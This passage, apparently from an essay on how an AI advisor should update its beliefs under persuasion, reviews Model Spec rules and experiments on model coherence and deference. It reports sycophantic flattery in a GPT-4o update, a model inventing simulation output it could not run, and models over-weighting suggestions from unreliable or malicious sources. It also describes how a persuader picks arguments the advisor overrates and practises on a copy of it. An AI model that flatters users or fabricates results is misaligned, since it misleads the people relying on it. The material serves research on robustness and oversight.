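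| 50% | 1.9 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 1.3 | 0.12 |

Even a one in ten chance that the studies were selected removes most of their evidential weight. To account for this, the advisor needed only a reasonable guess about how the studies reached it, not a special prior.

The same reasoning applies to the user who sent ten messages. Suppose that one in ten users whose claims are false would keep sending equally persuasive messages. The messages can then be at most ten times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, whether there are ten of them or a hundred. An advisor that starts at 0.001 would never go above about 0.01 on this evidence, whereas the one that took each message at face value reached 0.51. An advisor that starts at 0.10 could reach at most 0.53. The advisor can still give the blood test full weight, because the user can't put a false result into the hospital's records.

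A persuader's argument is therefore weak evidence if the persuader would have offered an equally good one for a false claim. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, reaches this conclusion from experience in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013). Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox history of the ancient world and found it obviously right, then thought the same of the rebuttals, and then of the replies to the rebuttals. Other fringe historians were nearly as convincing, though their theories contradicted one another. Since false theories in this field seemed as convincing as true ones, Alexander decided to ignore how convincing they were and trust the archaeologists.

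The reasoning in the essay, which people sometimes cite in defense of stubborn priors, is ordinary Bayesian updating with a likelihood ratio of about 1. It applies only where the reader can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Convincing cases for both sides are common in ancient history and much rarer in arithmetic. If an advisor is convinced by 90% of arguments for true claims and 80% of arguments for false ones in one subject, being convinced has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If the figures in another subject are 95% and 2%, the ratio is about 48. A developer could measure these rates by giving the advisor arguments for claims known to be true or false, and then set how much it discounts convincing arguments in each subject.

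### Where a model of the persuader runs out

An advisor that models the persuader correctly doesn't need an extreme prior. But a skilled persuader looks for places where the advisor's model is wrong.

A persuader might have 100 arguments for a false claim, all worthless, so each should have a likelihood ratio of 1. The advisor's estimates of these ratios are right on average, but vary with a standard deviation of one doubling of the odds. If the advisor heard all 100, its errors would tend to cancel. But the persuader sends only the ten that the advisor overrates most. Together, these appear to justify doubling the odds about 17 times, enough to multiply them by more than 100,000 and raise a credence of 0.001 above 0.99.

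An advisor that knew about the selection would expect about 17 doublings from any determined persuader and would ignore anything short of that. This requires knowing roughly how many arguments the persuader threw away and how large the advisor's own errors are. A persuader who can practice on a copy of the advisor can also search for arguments that get past the correction. An extreme prior doesn't solve this problem, because one in a thousand was far too weak here and a much stronger prior would make the advisor dismiss honest users too. A fixed rule, such as requiring a pharmacist to approve any double dose, does better because it applies however convincing the argument is and doesn't depend on the advisor's estimates.

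### Predictability and commitment

An overseer may also want to know in advance what the advisor will do. With an extreme prior, whether the advisor ever recommends a double dose depends on how many messages a user sends and how strong the advisor finds them, so the overseer would have to imagine every possible conversation. The fixed rule lets the overseer check the recommendations alone. OpenAI (2025) makes a related argument in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The document includes default instructions partly because a model that derived everything from general principles would be less predictable. Its examples are mundane, such as whether to explain code or just supply it, but predictability matters more for questions about doses.

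Commitment is valuable because users adapt to whatever works. Suppose 100 patients a month need the double dose, and each gains 5 units from getting it. Anyone who gets it by lying causes 20 units of harm. The advisor can't tell the two groups apart, but a pharmacist can, though each consultation reduces the benefit by 1 unit. While nobody lies, skipping the pharmacist produces 500 units a month instead of 400, so an advisor that considers each request on its merits will skip the check. As people learn this, some will start lying, and once 25 a month succeed, the harm cancels the entire benefit. If the advisor always consults the pharmacist, lying doesn't work, and the benefit stays at 400 units a month.

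Under that policy, the advisor consults the pharmacist even when it may be almost certain that the user is honest, because liars have stopped coming. The benefit comes from the commitment to check. A prior that most users lie would be false, because the policy keeps liars away. An advisor that foresaw how users would adapt could adopt the policy without a rule requiring it, but it would have to keep checking in every conversation where skipping the check looked harmless.

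### The costs of not listening

An extreme prior does harm if the developer sets it wrongly. Suppose a developer chooses 1,000 false-sounding claims that persuaders like to push and sets the advisor's prior for each at 0.001. If that prior were calibrated, about one of the claims would be true. If 20 are true, the prior should have been 0.02, and a document with a likelihood ratio of 100 should raise the advisor's credence to 0.67. Its credence instead rises only to 0.09, so it rejects good evidence for each of the 20 true claims.

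An advisor with an extreme prior turns away the people who could teach it the most. A nurse who learned this morning that a manufacturer had recalled a drug knows something that the advisor's training data cannot contain, but to the advisor she looks like every other user with an improbable story. If the advisor learns whom to trust from what they say, the mistake also affects later questions. In the earlier example with a good judge and a guesser, an advisor with a credence of only 0.001 in B would lower its probability that the user is a good judge from 0.50 to 0.29 after the user answers B.

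A source discount causes a milder version of this mistake. With an exponent of 1/4, a message that should get a likelihood ratio of 16 gets a ratio of 2, whether it comes from a manipulator or a toxicologist. A developer can relax the discount for users whose identity the advisor can confirm, but many well-informed people will never verify theirs. Researchers have also measured how closely a language model's resistance to users correlates with its resistance to good evidence, which matters for any training method meant to produce resistance to users alone.

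Extreme priors also make the advisor's reported confidence misleading. If the evidence supports a credence of 0.10 that a higher dose would be safe, but the advisor reports 0.001 because its developer feared that people would talk it into unsafe advice, the patient gets a safety precaution presented as a medical estimate. A patient who would have asked for a blood test at any chance above 5% won't ask for one. As with the allergy forecast discussed earlier, the advisor should report the credence the evidence supports and leave the caution for the decision.

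Fixed rules have their own weakness when the system only gives advice. A robot can act against its beliefs, but much of an advisor's job is telling people what it believes. If it says that a double dose is 92% likely to be safe but that it isn't allowed to recommend one, some patients will take the double dose. Forbidding it to give the number would prevent this, but would also withhold information from patients who would have used it well. A better rule might let the advisor give the number and the reason for the pharmacist's check, and have the pharmacist control the supply of the drug.

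### What developers have written down

OpenAI's guidance relies heavily on fixed rules. In the October 2025 Model Spec, instructions have levels of authority, and neither developers nor users can override the top level, called "root". Root instructions are mostly prohibitions, and when two of them conflict, the model should do nothing. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the top level had the same authority as OpenAI's system messages until September 2025. OpenAI then moved it above them so that nothing in a conversation could override it. Doing nothing is a sensible default for most dangerous requests, but it isn't always safe, as the earlier poisoning example shows.

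One instruction in the 2025 version comes closer to a stubborn belief. The model should not let a user's messages, or its own earlier ones, influence how it interprets a higher-level principle, whether those messages contain commands or moral arguments. Even if a user has an excellent argument that a rule doesn't apply, the model is supposed to set it aside. OpenAI also gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority by default. If a web page contains the words "double the dose", the advisor should not treat them as an order. The words may still be evidence about the dose, and their lack of authority doesn't determine how much they should change the advisor's credence.

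OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a new root-level rule that separates what a model believes from how it acts. Unless explicitly told otherwise, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even when the task looks like a simulation or a test. A model that is 99% sure it is in a test must still act as though the patient records it is about to delete belong to real people. Mowshowitz finds it odd that the rule mentions only side effects, since direct effects should count too. He also regrets that OpenAI moved a broader principle, about controlling and communicating side effects, from root to a level that users can override.

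The revised document has a new section on oversight, which Mowshowitz welcomes. The model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and should report when it disagrees with people's decisions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) had already explained that models should follow the company's chain of command instead of acting on their own view of what benefits humanity. Such a rule applies however sure the model is that its overseers are wrong, so it avoids the problem of fully updated deference if training instills it. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* also calls for good judgment in situations that the instructions don't cover.

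The rules on sycophancy and uncertainty have been weaker. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Don't be sycophantic" as a user-level instruction and "Express uncertainty" as only a guideline in the February 2025 version. Under the October 2025 version's definitions, a user can explicitly override a user-level instruction, while context alone can override a guideline. OpenAI's example is that asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. By the same logic, a user who asks for a quick, decisive answer might not be warned that the advisor has little evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"* quotes OpenAI's wish, in the February version, for a "firm sounding board" rather than a sponge for praise. That describes how to give feedback on someone's work, but doesn't specify how far a user's claim about a drug should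 change the model's estimate.

Later versions of OpenAI's Model Spec go further. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. Under the October revision, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). An advisor that reported 0.001 when its evidence supported 0.10 would break that principle, so OpenAI's current guidance favors firm rules on conduct over extreme priors.

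Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's published constitution for its model Claude with OpenAI's rules of action, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. A model that relies on character has to use more judgment, so it matters more that its credences are sound. Following rules takes less judgment, but somebody has to have foreseen the case. Mowshowitz has argued that a purely rule-based approach will fail as models become more capable, and complains that many of the examples OpenAI added in 2026 have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. A hard case for an advisor would be a user who makes a surprising but plausible claim that nobody can check before the patient needs an answer.

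Training can also weaken the effect of written rules. The instruction against sycophancy was already in the Model Spec in April 2025, when OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that it soon withdrew because it was "overly flattering or agreeable", in the words of OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticizes OpenAI for adding this reward and for releasing the update despite problems it had recognized. Flattery was still a problem in October 2026, when OpenAI changed GPT-6 for some ChatGPT users to reduce it, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*.

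OpenAI describes the Model Spec as a target and acknowledges that its models don't fully meet it. The document is therefore good evidence of which kinds of stubbornness the company wants, but weak evidence that a model will hold its position under pressure from a user. A hospital that needs certainty about double doses can put the rule in its prescribing software, which will reject the order unless a pharmacist enters a code, regardless of the model's beliefs.

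## Experiments on whether language models update coherently

The proposals so far mostly assume that an advisor can calculate a posterior once it has a prior and a likelihood ratio. Many language models can't do this reliably when they have to answer immediately. Recent ones usually can if the problem gives all the numbers and they first reason in writing. At least one can also handle problems with no exact solution when it has a tool for running code. How coherent a model looks depends on which of five measures researchers use, because each misses some kinds of error.

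### Betting against a model's forecasts

The simplest test is to ask a model for several related probabilities and look for a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses whatever happens. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, did this with questions about future events. They checked three rules, using ten sets of questions for each:

- The probabilities of an event and its opposite should sum to 1.
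- A claim should never be more probable than a weaker claim that follows from it.
- Two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability.

When each question had its own chat, more than half the question sets produced a Dutch book for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and an 88% chance that it would not. It gave Russia a 60% chance of controlling at least 70% of Donbass, but an 80% chance of controlling at least 75%. When the questions came one after another in a single chat, the failure rate fell to 10% for Gemini and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model.

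A model that can see its first answer can subtract it from 1 to get the second. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no lasting beliefs to apply them to. The shop owner in the earlier example, who asked about a late shipment on Monday and an on-time one on Tuesday, could therefore still lose money if he used separate chats.

The failure rate for separate chats is probably somewhat inflated. The test counts any inconsistency as a failure, so answers of 50% for a Democratic victory and 55% for its opposite count as much as the Taiwan answers. The researchers also left some randomness in the models' replies, so the same question could get two different numbers. And some of the supposedly equivalent questions aren't equivalent. Nvidia's share price can dip below $100 during the day without closing below it, and a court can block a rule temporarily without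 striking it down.

These tests also look only at probabilities held at one time, so a model could pass them however badly it responded to evidence afterwards.

### Checking an update against the model's own numbers

BASIL, the method introduced earlier, tests updating by deriving a posterior from the prior and likelihoods that the model itself reports. Its main measure is:

Bayesian error = √(average of (reported posterior − derived posterior)²)

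Atwell and colleagues applied this measure to predictions of how conversations would end, moral judgments, and judgments of what different cultures accept. Before any mention of an opinion, the error was 0.20 for GPT-4o mini, 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.45 for Mistral 7B. These errors are large on a scale from 0 to 1, but they depend on how the researchers ask. When they asked GPT-4o mini how many times out of ten it would call a claim true, instead of asking for a percentage, its error rose from 0.20 to 0.42. Some of the measured error therefore comes from trouble reporting a number.

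The researchers then added the user's opinion to the prompt and measured the error again. They still compared the answer with a posterior derived from the other evidence alone, so a model that gave the opinion its proper weight could look less Bayesian. The average change can also hide opposite effects. For GPT-4o mini, the average change in error was only −0.01, but the opinion increased the error by 0.10 in cases where the model had already overreacted to the evidence. Where the model had underreacted, the opinion reduced the error by 0.10 because the pull toward the user happened to offset the underreaction.

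Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, use a different measure, the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. For pairs of competing claims, they calculate two quantities:

expected update = log(likelihood ratio)

observed update = log(posterior odds) − log(prior odds)

The coefficient is the correlation between the two over many cases. The probabilities come from the model's predictions of the next words. One case compares how likely the model is to complete "My favourite author is" with Shakespeare or with Jane Austen, before and after the speaker mentions a preference for social observers. Over 6,460 cases, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with about 15 billion parameters. Larger models almost always scored higher than smaller ones in the same family.

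A correlation does not depend on the overall scale of the updates, so a model whose updates were always a tenth of the correct size on the log scale would get a perfect score. This is a serious gap because every model updated too little. Even in the best one, each extra unit of expected update produced only 0.48 units of observed update, roughly the effect of tempering with an exponent of one half. Imran and colleagues suspect that the models underreacted because the evidence sentences were much less probable than the names, but they leave the question open. They also tested only models trained to predict text, not models trained further to be chatbots.

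### Changes of mind that someone could predict

A Bayesian never expects to change their mind in a particular direction. In the earlier infection example, the two possible posteriors were 0.5 and 0.125, and their average, weighted by the probability of each test result, equals the prior of 0.2.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this property into a test. They collect a model's starting and later credences on many questions and fit a straight line:

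change in credence = M × starting credence + constant

The score is the slope M, which should be zero. If it is positive, the model tends to grow more confident in whatever it already believed. The experiments tested six models on forecasts, on opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model estimated the credence expressed in each step of the reasoning.

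M was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject in which the model reasoned step by step. It averaged 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for r/ChangeMyView. When M is 0.10, a model that starts at 0.9 gains 0.08 more at each step than one that starts at 0.1. Instructions to think critically lowered the average M only from 0.075 to 0.072.

A model could pass this test while ignoring the evidence, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to raise or lower each credence by 0.05. The test could also fail a perfect Bayesian whose priors are badly calibrated. Suppose claims it puts at 0.7 are true 90% of the time, and claims it puts at 0.3 are true 10% of the time. Conclusive evidence would move the first group up to 0.9 on average and the second down to 0.1, so M would be 1 even though every update was correct. Priors too close to 0.5 are probably not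 the main explanation for the forecasting results, because He and colleagues found that scores further from zero went with less accurate predictions, though nobody can run that check on questions of value.

### Distance from a known answer

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by constructing questions whose correct posterior they know. They can then measure how far the model's answer is from that posterior, or how much loss the error causes in a decision. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the loss and divide it into two parts.

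Suppose the correct probability of an infection is 0.3, needless treatment does 2 units of harm and a missed infection does 8. The expected harm is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units from treatment and 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 from waiting, so treatment is the better choice, as it is at any probability above 0.2. A model that reports 0.15 and recommends waiting adds 1 unit of expected harm because its probability is too low. One that reports 0.25 and recommends waiting adds the same amount because it didn't act on its probability. A model that reports 0.95 and recommends treatment adds none, so this measure doesn't detect large errors that leave the decision unchanged.

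On the easiest problems, GPT-5.5 lost nothing with medium reasoning, but without reasoning it often chose actions that did not fit its stated credences. Even when the researchers told it the probability, it picked the matching action only 87% to 90% of the time without reasoning. On harder problems with five features, most of the losses for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro came from inaccurate beliefs, even at high reasoning effort.

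Some of those beliefs may have been reasonable, because a posterior is correct only under a particular account of how the data arose. The benchmark's answers assumed that only the number of features present mattered, but the prompt didn't mention this. The losses fell when Sun and colleagues scored the replies on the assumption that it mattered which features were present.

### Twenty Questions and ProteinWorld

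Filbry and colleagues also followed models through series of updates in two games. In Twenty Questions, a model tries to identify an animal from yes-or-no answers. After each answer, it rates how well every candidate on its list fits the answers so far, and the researchers convert the ratings into credences. They separately ask the model how likely each animal would be to produce each answer, and use those likelihoods to calculate what the credences should have been. Like BASIL, this tests only whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other.

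In ProteinWorld, the model has to identify which of eight fictional proteins it is testing, using up to six experiments. Software generates new proteins for each world, so the model can't have read about them. The prompt gives the prior, the distribution of every protein's properties and the way each experiment measures them. In the simple version, an experiment reveals one property exactly, and the likelihood comes from the formula for a bell curve. In the hard version, properties affect one another nonlinearly and most results are noisy, so no exact formula exists and a program estimates the likelihoods by simulation.

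Without reasoning, all five models tested soon drifted far from the correct credences in both games. In one example from the simple version, a measurement should have given one protein a credence of 0.967 and another 0.033. Gemma 4 31B gave them 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning. The evidence favored the first protein by about 29 to 1, but the model treated it as less than 2 to 1. With reasoning, it gave exactly the right credences.

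In the simple version, newer models with reasoning were nearly exact regardless of how many experiments they had seen, and their remaining errors were mostly arithmetic mistakes. In Twenty Questions, Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. This accuracy took a lot of computation. The models often rechecked a correct result for thousands more words, which would be inefficient if they did it for every remark a user makes.

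Reasoning was not enough for the hard version. In one example with four proteins, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave these credences after two experiments:

| Protein | Correct | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Glycorectin | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Luminase | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.27 |

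With reasoning only, the model concluded that it needed a simulation and, unable to run one, made up the output. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it often treated properties as if they always equaled their averages. It then ruled out two proteins that together had a 42% chance of being the right one, and no later experiment could have made them candidates again. With code, it wrote a correct program that drew a million samples for each protein. Gemma 4 31B did not make up simulation output when it had no code tool, so not all reasoning models have this fault.

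### Choosing the next experiment

Inaccurate credences also lead to poor choices of experiment. In both games, software uses the current credences to choose the question or experiment with the highest expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty. If eight proteins are equally likely, an experiment that separates four of them from the other four has an expected gain of 1 bit, while one that tests for a single protein has an expected gain of 0.54 bits. But if the model has wrongly ruled out all four proteins in one group, the software calculates an expected gain of zero for the first experiment.

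For comparison, Filbry and colleagues ran a Bayesian program that updated correctly and chose its own experiments. In both games, models without reasoning ended with at least 30 percentage points less credence in the true answer than the program did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the program on the simple ProteinWorld, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with code matched it on the hard one. The gap includes the harm from both misreading results and choosing poor experiments, so it overstates the harm from the choices alone.

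### Which findings of incoherence still hold

Given these results, the claim that language models cannot apply Bayes' rule in a conversation is no longer true in general. It still applies to models that answer without reasoning, and to smaller or older models such as most of those in the BASIL and Bayesian Coherence Coefficient experiments. Gemini 2.5 Pro is several versions old, so current models with a code tool can probably do at least as well.

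The results also weaken one reason for putting the Bayesian calculation in outside software. BED-LLM, a system by Deepro Choudhury and colleagues, asks a language model only for single likelihoods and tracks the beliefs itself. In Twenty Questions, three newer reasoning models did about as well when prompted to carry out the whole procedure themselves. Filbry and colleagues would still explicitly record the credences, so that they stay the same between conversations and people can inspect them.

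The same study found that reasoning models are still incoherent between separate chats. There is also still evidence that models entrench their opinions on open-ended questions. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had a positive Martingale Score in all nine of its step-by-step tests. Doing well on ProteinWorld doesn't show that a model can estimate the likelihoods in a moral argument, where nobody supplies them.

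### Learning from a Bayesian teacher

Developers can also train a model to update better. Linlu Qiu and colleagues did this with a method called Bayesian teaching. In their main task, an assistant recommends one of three flights, learns which the user prefers, and repeats this for five rounds. A Bayesian program keeps a credence for each combination of preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The researchers train one language model to copy the program's recommendations, including the wrong ones, and train another on the user's true choices.

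Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with Gemma 2 9B in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs*. The model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the model trained on true choices and about a third for the untrained one. This measure favors the model that learned from the program, but there is also a plausible reason why a model would learn more from good guesses than from right answers. In the first round, the model doesn't know the user's preferences, so the right answer looks arbitrary, whereas the program's guess depends only on information that the model also has.

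In the same study, the researchers tested whether such a model holds Bayesian beliefs or only acts as if it did. They trained simple classifiers to read the program's credences from the language model's internal activity. This worked for both trained models, and better for the one with the Bayesian teacher. But a classifier can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also altered the internal activity to insert a different belief about the user, and checked whether the recommendation changed when it should and only then. The model with the Bayesian teacher responded correctly 77% of the time and the other model 52%, where chance was 50%.

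They also put the decoded credences into the program's own formula for choosing a flight. Agreement with the program rose from 84% to 86% for the first model and from 69% to 78% for the second. The first model was therefore already using nearly all the information the classifiers could decode, and its remaining errors came mostly from imperfect beliefs. The second model encoded useful information about the user that it didn't use when choosing flights.

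This partly meets Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that a belief be a representation the model uses in producing its answers. Tsvilodub and colleagues stop short of calling the model a genuine Bayesian decision maker. Changing its activity at a single point had no effect, so the belief appears to be spread over many layers and words. Agreement fell from 84% to 56% when the researchers restricted the model to passing beliefs from one round to the next, but only to 68% when they restricted it to gathering all the evidence at once. The model seems to reread the conversation more than it carries a posterior forward, so an overseer may find no single stored credence to inspect.

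### Rewarding consistency with the model's own likelihoods

Atwell and colleagues tried training without an outside teacher. Their first method, BayesSFT, collects the 600 answers in which a model came closest to its own derived posterior, and trains it to give those answers whether or not the prompt mentions an opinion. The second, BayesDPO, shows it pairs of answers and rewards the more consistent one. They tested both only on Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model. The numbers below are average shifts in log-odds toward an opinion, and a shift of 0.69 doubles the odds:

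| How researchers asked | Model | Shift toward a third party | Extra shift toward the user | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once | Original | −0.04 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| Once | BayesSFT | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| Once | BayesDPO | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Five times | Original | 0.17 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
| Five times | BayesSFT | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Five times | BayesDPO | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.34 |

Both methods reduced the Bayesian error. BayesSFT also removed most of the user's special influence, but largely by making the model defer to everyone. When the researchers asked each question five times, the total shift was larger after BayesSFT than before it. BayesDPO reduced the total shift either way, so it looks like the better method.

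They also tested a correction that needs no training. It adjusts the model's priors using questions with known answers, then multiplies the odds of each reported posterior by the same factor as the odds of its prior. This reduced the average Bayesian error, whereas adjusting the priors alone increased it. But the method doesn't correct overreaction to evidence. Suppose a model's own likelihood ratio is 2 and it responds as though the ratio were 4. From a prior of 0.5, it reports 0.80 when it should report 0.67. If the method lowers the prior to 0.02, the adjusted posterior is 0.075 when it should be 0.04. The error is smaller in percentage points, but the odds are still twice what they should be.

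### Learning which questions to ask

Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program that asks the question with the highest expected information gain. The tasks were to work out the contents of three hidden logic circuits, recommend a film after ten comparisons, and guess a secret word. One version learned only the program's questions and final decisions, while another also learned to write down the program's beliefs before each step.

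| Result | Untrained | Questions and decisions only | With written beliefs | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Best film recommended | 3% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32 | 19 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Writing down beliefs helped little with the circuits, where the answers to the questions provided most of the solution. It helped a lot with films, because the model had to combine its comparisons into an estimate of the user's tastes. Without the written beliefs, the model often gathered enough information but failed to draw the right conclusion.

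The trained models beat the best published score by a general language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro) on both tasks that allowed a comparison. But models trained on two of the three tasks did no better than the untrained model on the third, and one did worse. Qiu and colleagues did report that Bayesian teaching carried over from flights to other recommendation and shopping tasks, but those tasks are more alike than tasks about circuits and films. Li and colleagues also point out that their program needs an explicit list of hypotheses and a likelihood for each answer, which most conversations with an advisor don't provide.

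More accurate credences don't guarantee better recommendations. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on synthetic data, hail forecasts, and clinical notes. Rewarding accurate probabilities made the model's probabilities more accurate but often improved its decisions much less. Rewarding good decisions improved its decisions but didn't make its stated probabilities much more accurate. Training on probabilities improved decisions more reliably when the model stated its probability first and chose an action with that number in its context. A developer who trains an advisor's credences should probably have it state them before it makes a recommendation.

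### Where the likelihoods come from

All these tests of updating take the likelihoods from either the researchers or the model, without checking whether the model's are accurate. ProteinWorld states them in the prompt, while BASIL, Twenty Questions and the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient use the model's own. In the flight task, the simulated user normally follows the same choice rule that the Bayesian program assumes, and never misremembers a preference or lies about one. Good results therefore show that a model can calculate with given likelihoods, but not that its assumptions about a real person are right.

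The advisor described earlier, which overestimated the user's reliability and so moved its credence in B to 0.64 instead of 0.33, would have a Bayesian error of zero. An advisor that judged the user's reliability correctly but miscalculated and moved to 0.40 would have a larger Bayesian error, even though its credence would be much closer to 0.33. To catch the first advisor's mistake, researchers have to know how often the user is right and compare that with how far the advisor moves its credence.

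## Experiments on how models weigh what users tell them

Researchers can test whether a model gives a source the right weight by telling it how often the source is right and measuring how far the source's suggestion moves its answer. Guo and colleagues did this in October 2026 with three small reasoning models of 2 to 4 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5, Gemma 4 and SmolLM3. Each model answered 800 four-option questions hundreds of times, with and without an added sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Other versions replaced the professor with a friend or a dog. The researchers used the share of runs in which a model picked an option as its credence in that option.

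### A push of constant size

A suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested option by about the same amount on average, whether the model had initially given that option a probability of 10%, 90% or anything in between. It barely changed the ratios between the other options' probabilities. The models' answers therefore changed roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes for a source of fixed reliability, which is to multiply the odds by a constant and so add a constant to the log-odds.

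The dog's suggestion changed the odds too much. On average, it multiplied them by about 11 in Qwen and 8 in Gemma, while the professor's multiplied them by about 47 and 31, respectively. By the earlier formula for four options, 3r/(1 − r), a multiplier of 11 is appropriate for a source that is right 79% of the time. In the running example, that multiplier would raise the credence in B from 0.20 to 0.73.

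For Qwen and Gemma, Guo and colleagues then replaced the dog with a predictor of stated accuracy, which picks evenly among the wrong options when it errs. Converted from log-odds to multipliers, the average results were:

| Stated accuracy | Multiplier by Bayes' rule | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 25% (chance) | 1 | 4.9 | 15 |
| 50% | 3 | 5.0 | 18 |
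| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

If a source is always wrong, the model should rule out whatever it suggests. Instead, Gemma went from choosing the suggested option in 49% of runs to choosing it in 73%, and Qwen went from 49% to 79%. Qwen responded nearly correctly when the source was right 95% of the time, so a test that used only reliable sources would not have revealed the problem.

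The models might have had reason to doubt the stated accuracy, because the suggestion was right on 41% of Gemma's questions and 44% of Qwen's regardless of the accuracy given in the prompt. But even a source with that accuracy would justify only about doubling the odds.

The models could move away from an option. When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the odds of X fell by a factor of about 22 in Qwen and 4.5 in Gemma. But the models failed to infer that a prediction from a source with 5% accuracy is evidence against the option it names. A suggestion from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still multiplied the odds of the suggested option by about 1.5 in both models. In another test, the suggestion appeared in an excerpt from a web page, with a warning not to rely on it. When the excerpt quoted a professor, the warning cut Gemma's multiplier from about 37 to 8, which is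 still far too high for a source labeled untrusted.

Guo and colleagues suggest that training could produce this pattern. Suppose a model receives a reward R whenever it picks the suggested option and is penalized, with weight β, for departing from its original behavior. The best policy adds R/β to the log-odds of the suggested option, regardless of who suggested it. With R = 1 and β = 0.6, that multiplies the odds by about 5. The gap between answers with and without a suggestion can differ from this, because training also changes the answers given without one. They tried this on a tiny network with one informative source and one uninformative source. After training, the network followed both, but the informative one more.

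That experiment shows that rewarding agreement could cause the pattern, but not that it did so in the three language models. The researchers had no training records for those models, and they chose to analyze the tiny network at a stage of training when its results resembled theirs.

### Whether it matters that the user is the one speaking

Shapira and colleagues made similar comparisons with four much larger models, two from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5) and two from OpenAI (the Luna and Terra versions of GPT-5.6). They took questions that a model had answered correctly, added a claim for a plausible wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools much more often than they followed the user. When the user and a professor backed different wrong options, a model that changed its answer usually switched to the professor's.

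The models did give slightly more weight to the user than to a neutral third party such as a friend, as BASIL had found with a far smaller model. Most models also moved nearly as far when a user reported a lookup tool's result as when they received it from the tool itself.

These models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20% to 50% and 90%. But the questions came from MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, so even a source that is right 20% of the time can be twice as accurate as guessing. The most worrying result from the small models was that they responded strongly to a source no better than chance, and this therefore remains untested in the large models.

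Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with users in order to please them. They told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer and might respond, and in the other that only a private grader would see it. In both, they told the models that the score depended only on factual correctness. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in each condition.

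The null result would mean little if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers added a second task to the same prompt. In this task, one choice earned points only if the user received the reply, while the other earned a fixed number regardless. The task and questions about who would see the answer checked that the models understood their audience and could act on that knowledge.

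The result is evidence against the idea that models adjust their factual answers to please whoever is watching. It is less informative about where the habit of agreeing came from. If human raters rewarded agreement during training, a model could have learned to agree in general, and would then do so in front of a grader too.

### Resistance to users and resistance to evidence

Shapira and colleagues then added questions that the models had got wrong, with the user or a credible source suggesting the right answer. These made up half of the new test. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the user's suggestions and 27% of the credible source's, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic on the user's suggestions alone, but it also adopted far fewer of the credible source's.

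A model that adopted every right suggestion and no wrong ones would have scored 50% in both cases. Opus 5, at 27%, could have accepted at most about 54% of the credible source's right answers, even if it rejected all the wrong ones. Sonnet 5, at 98%, must have accepted at least about 96% of the wrong ones.

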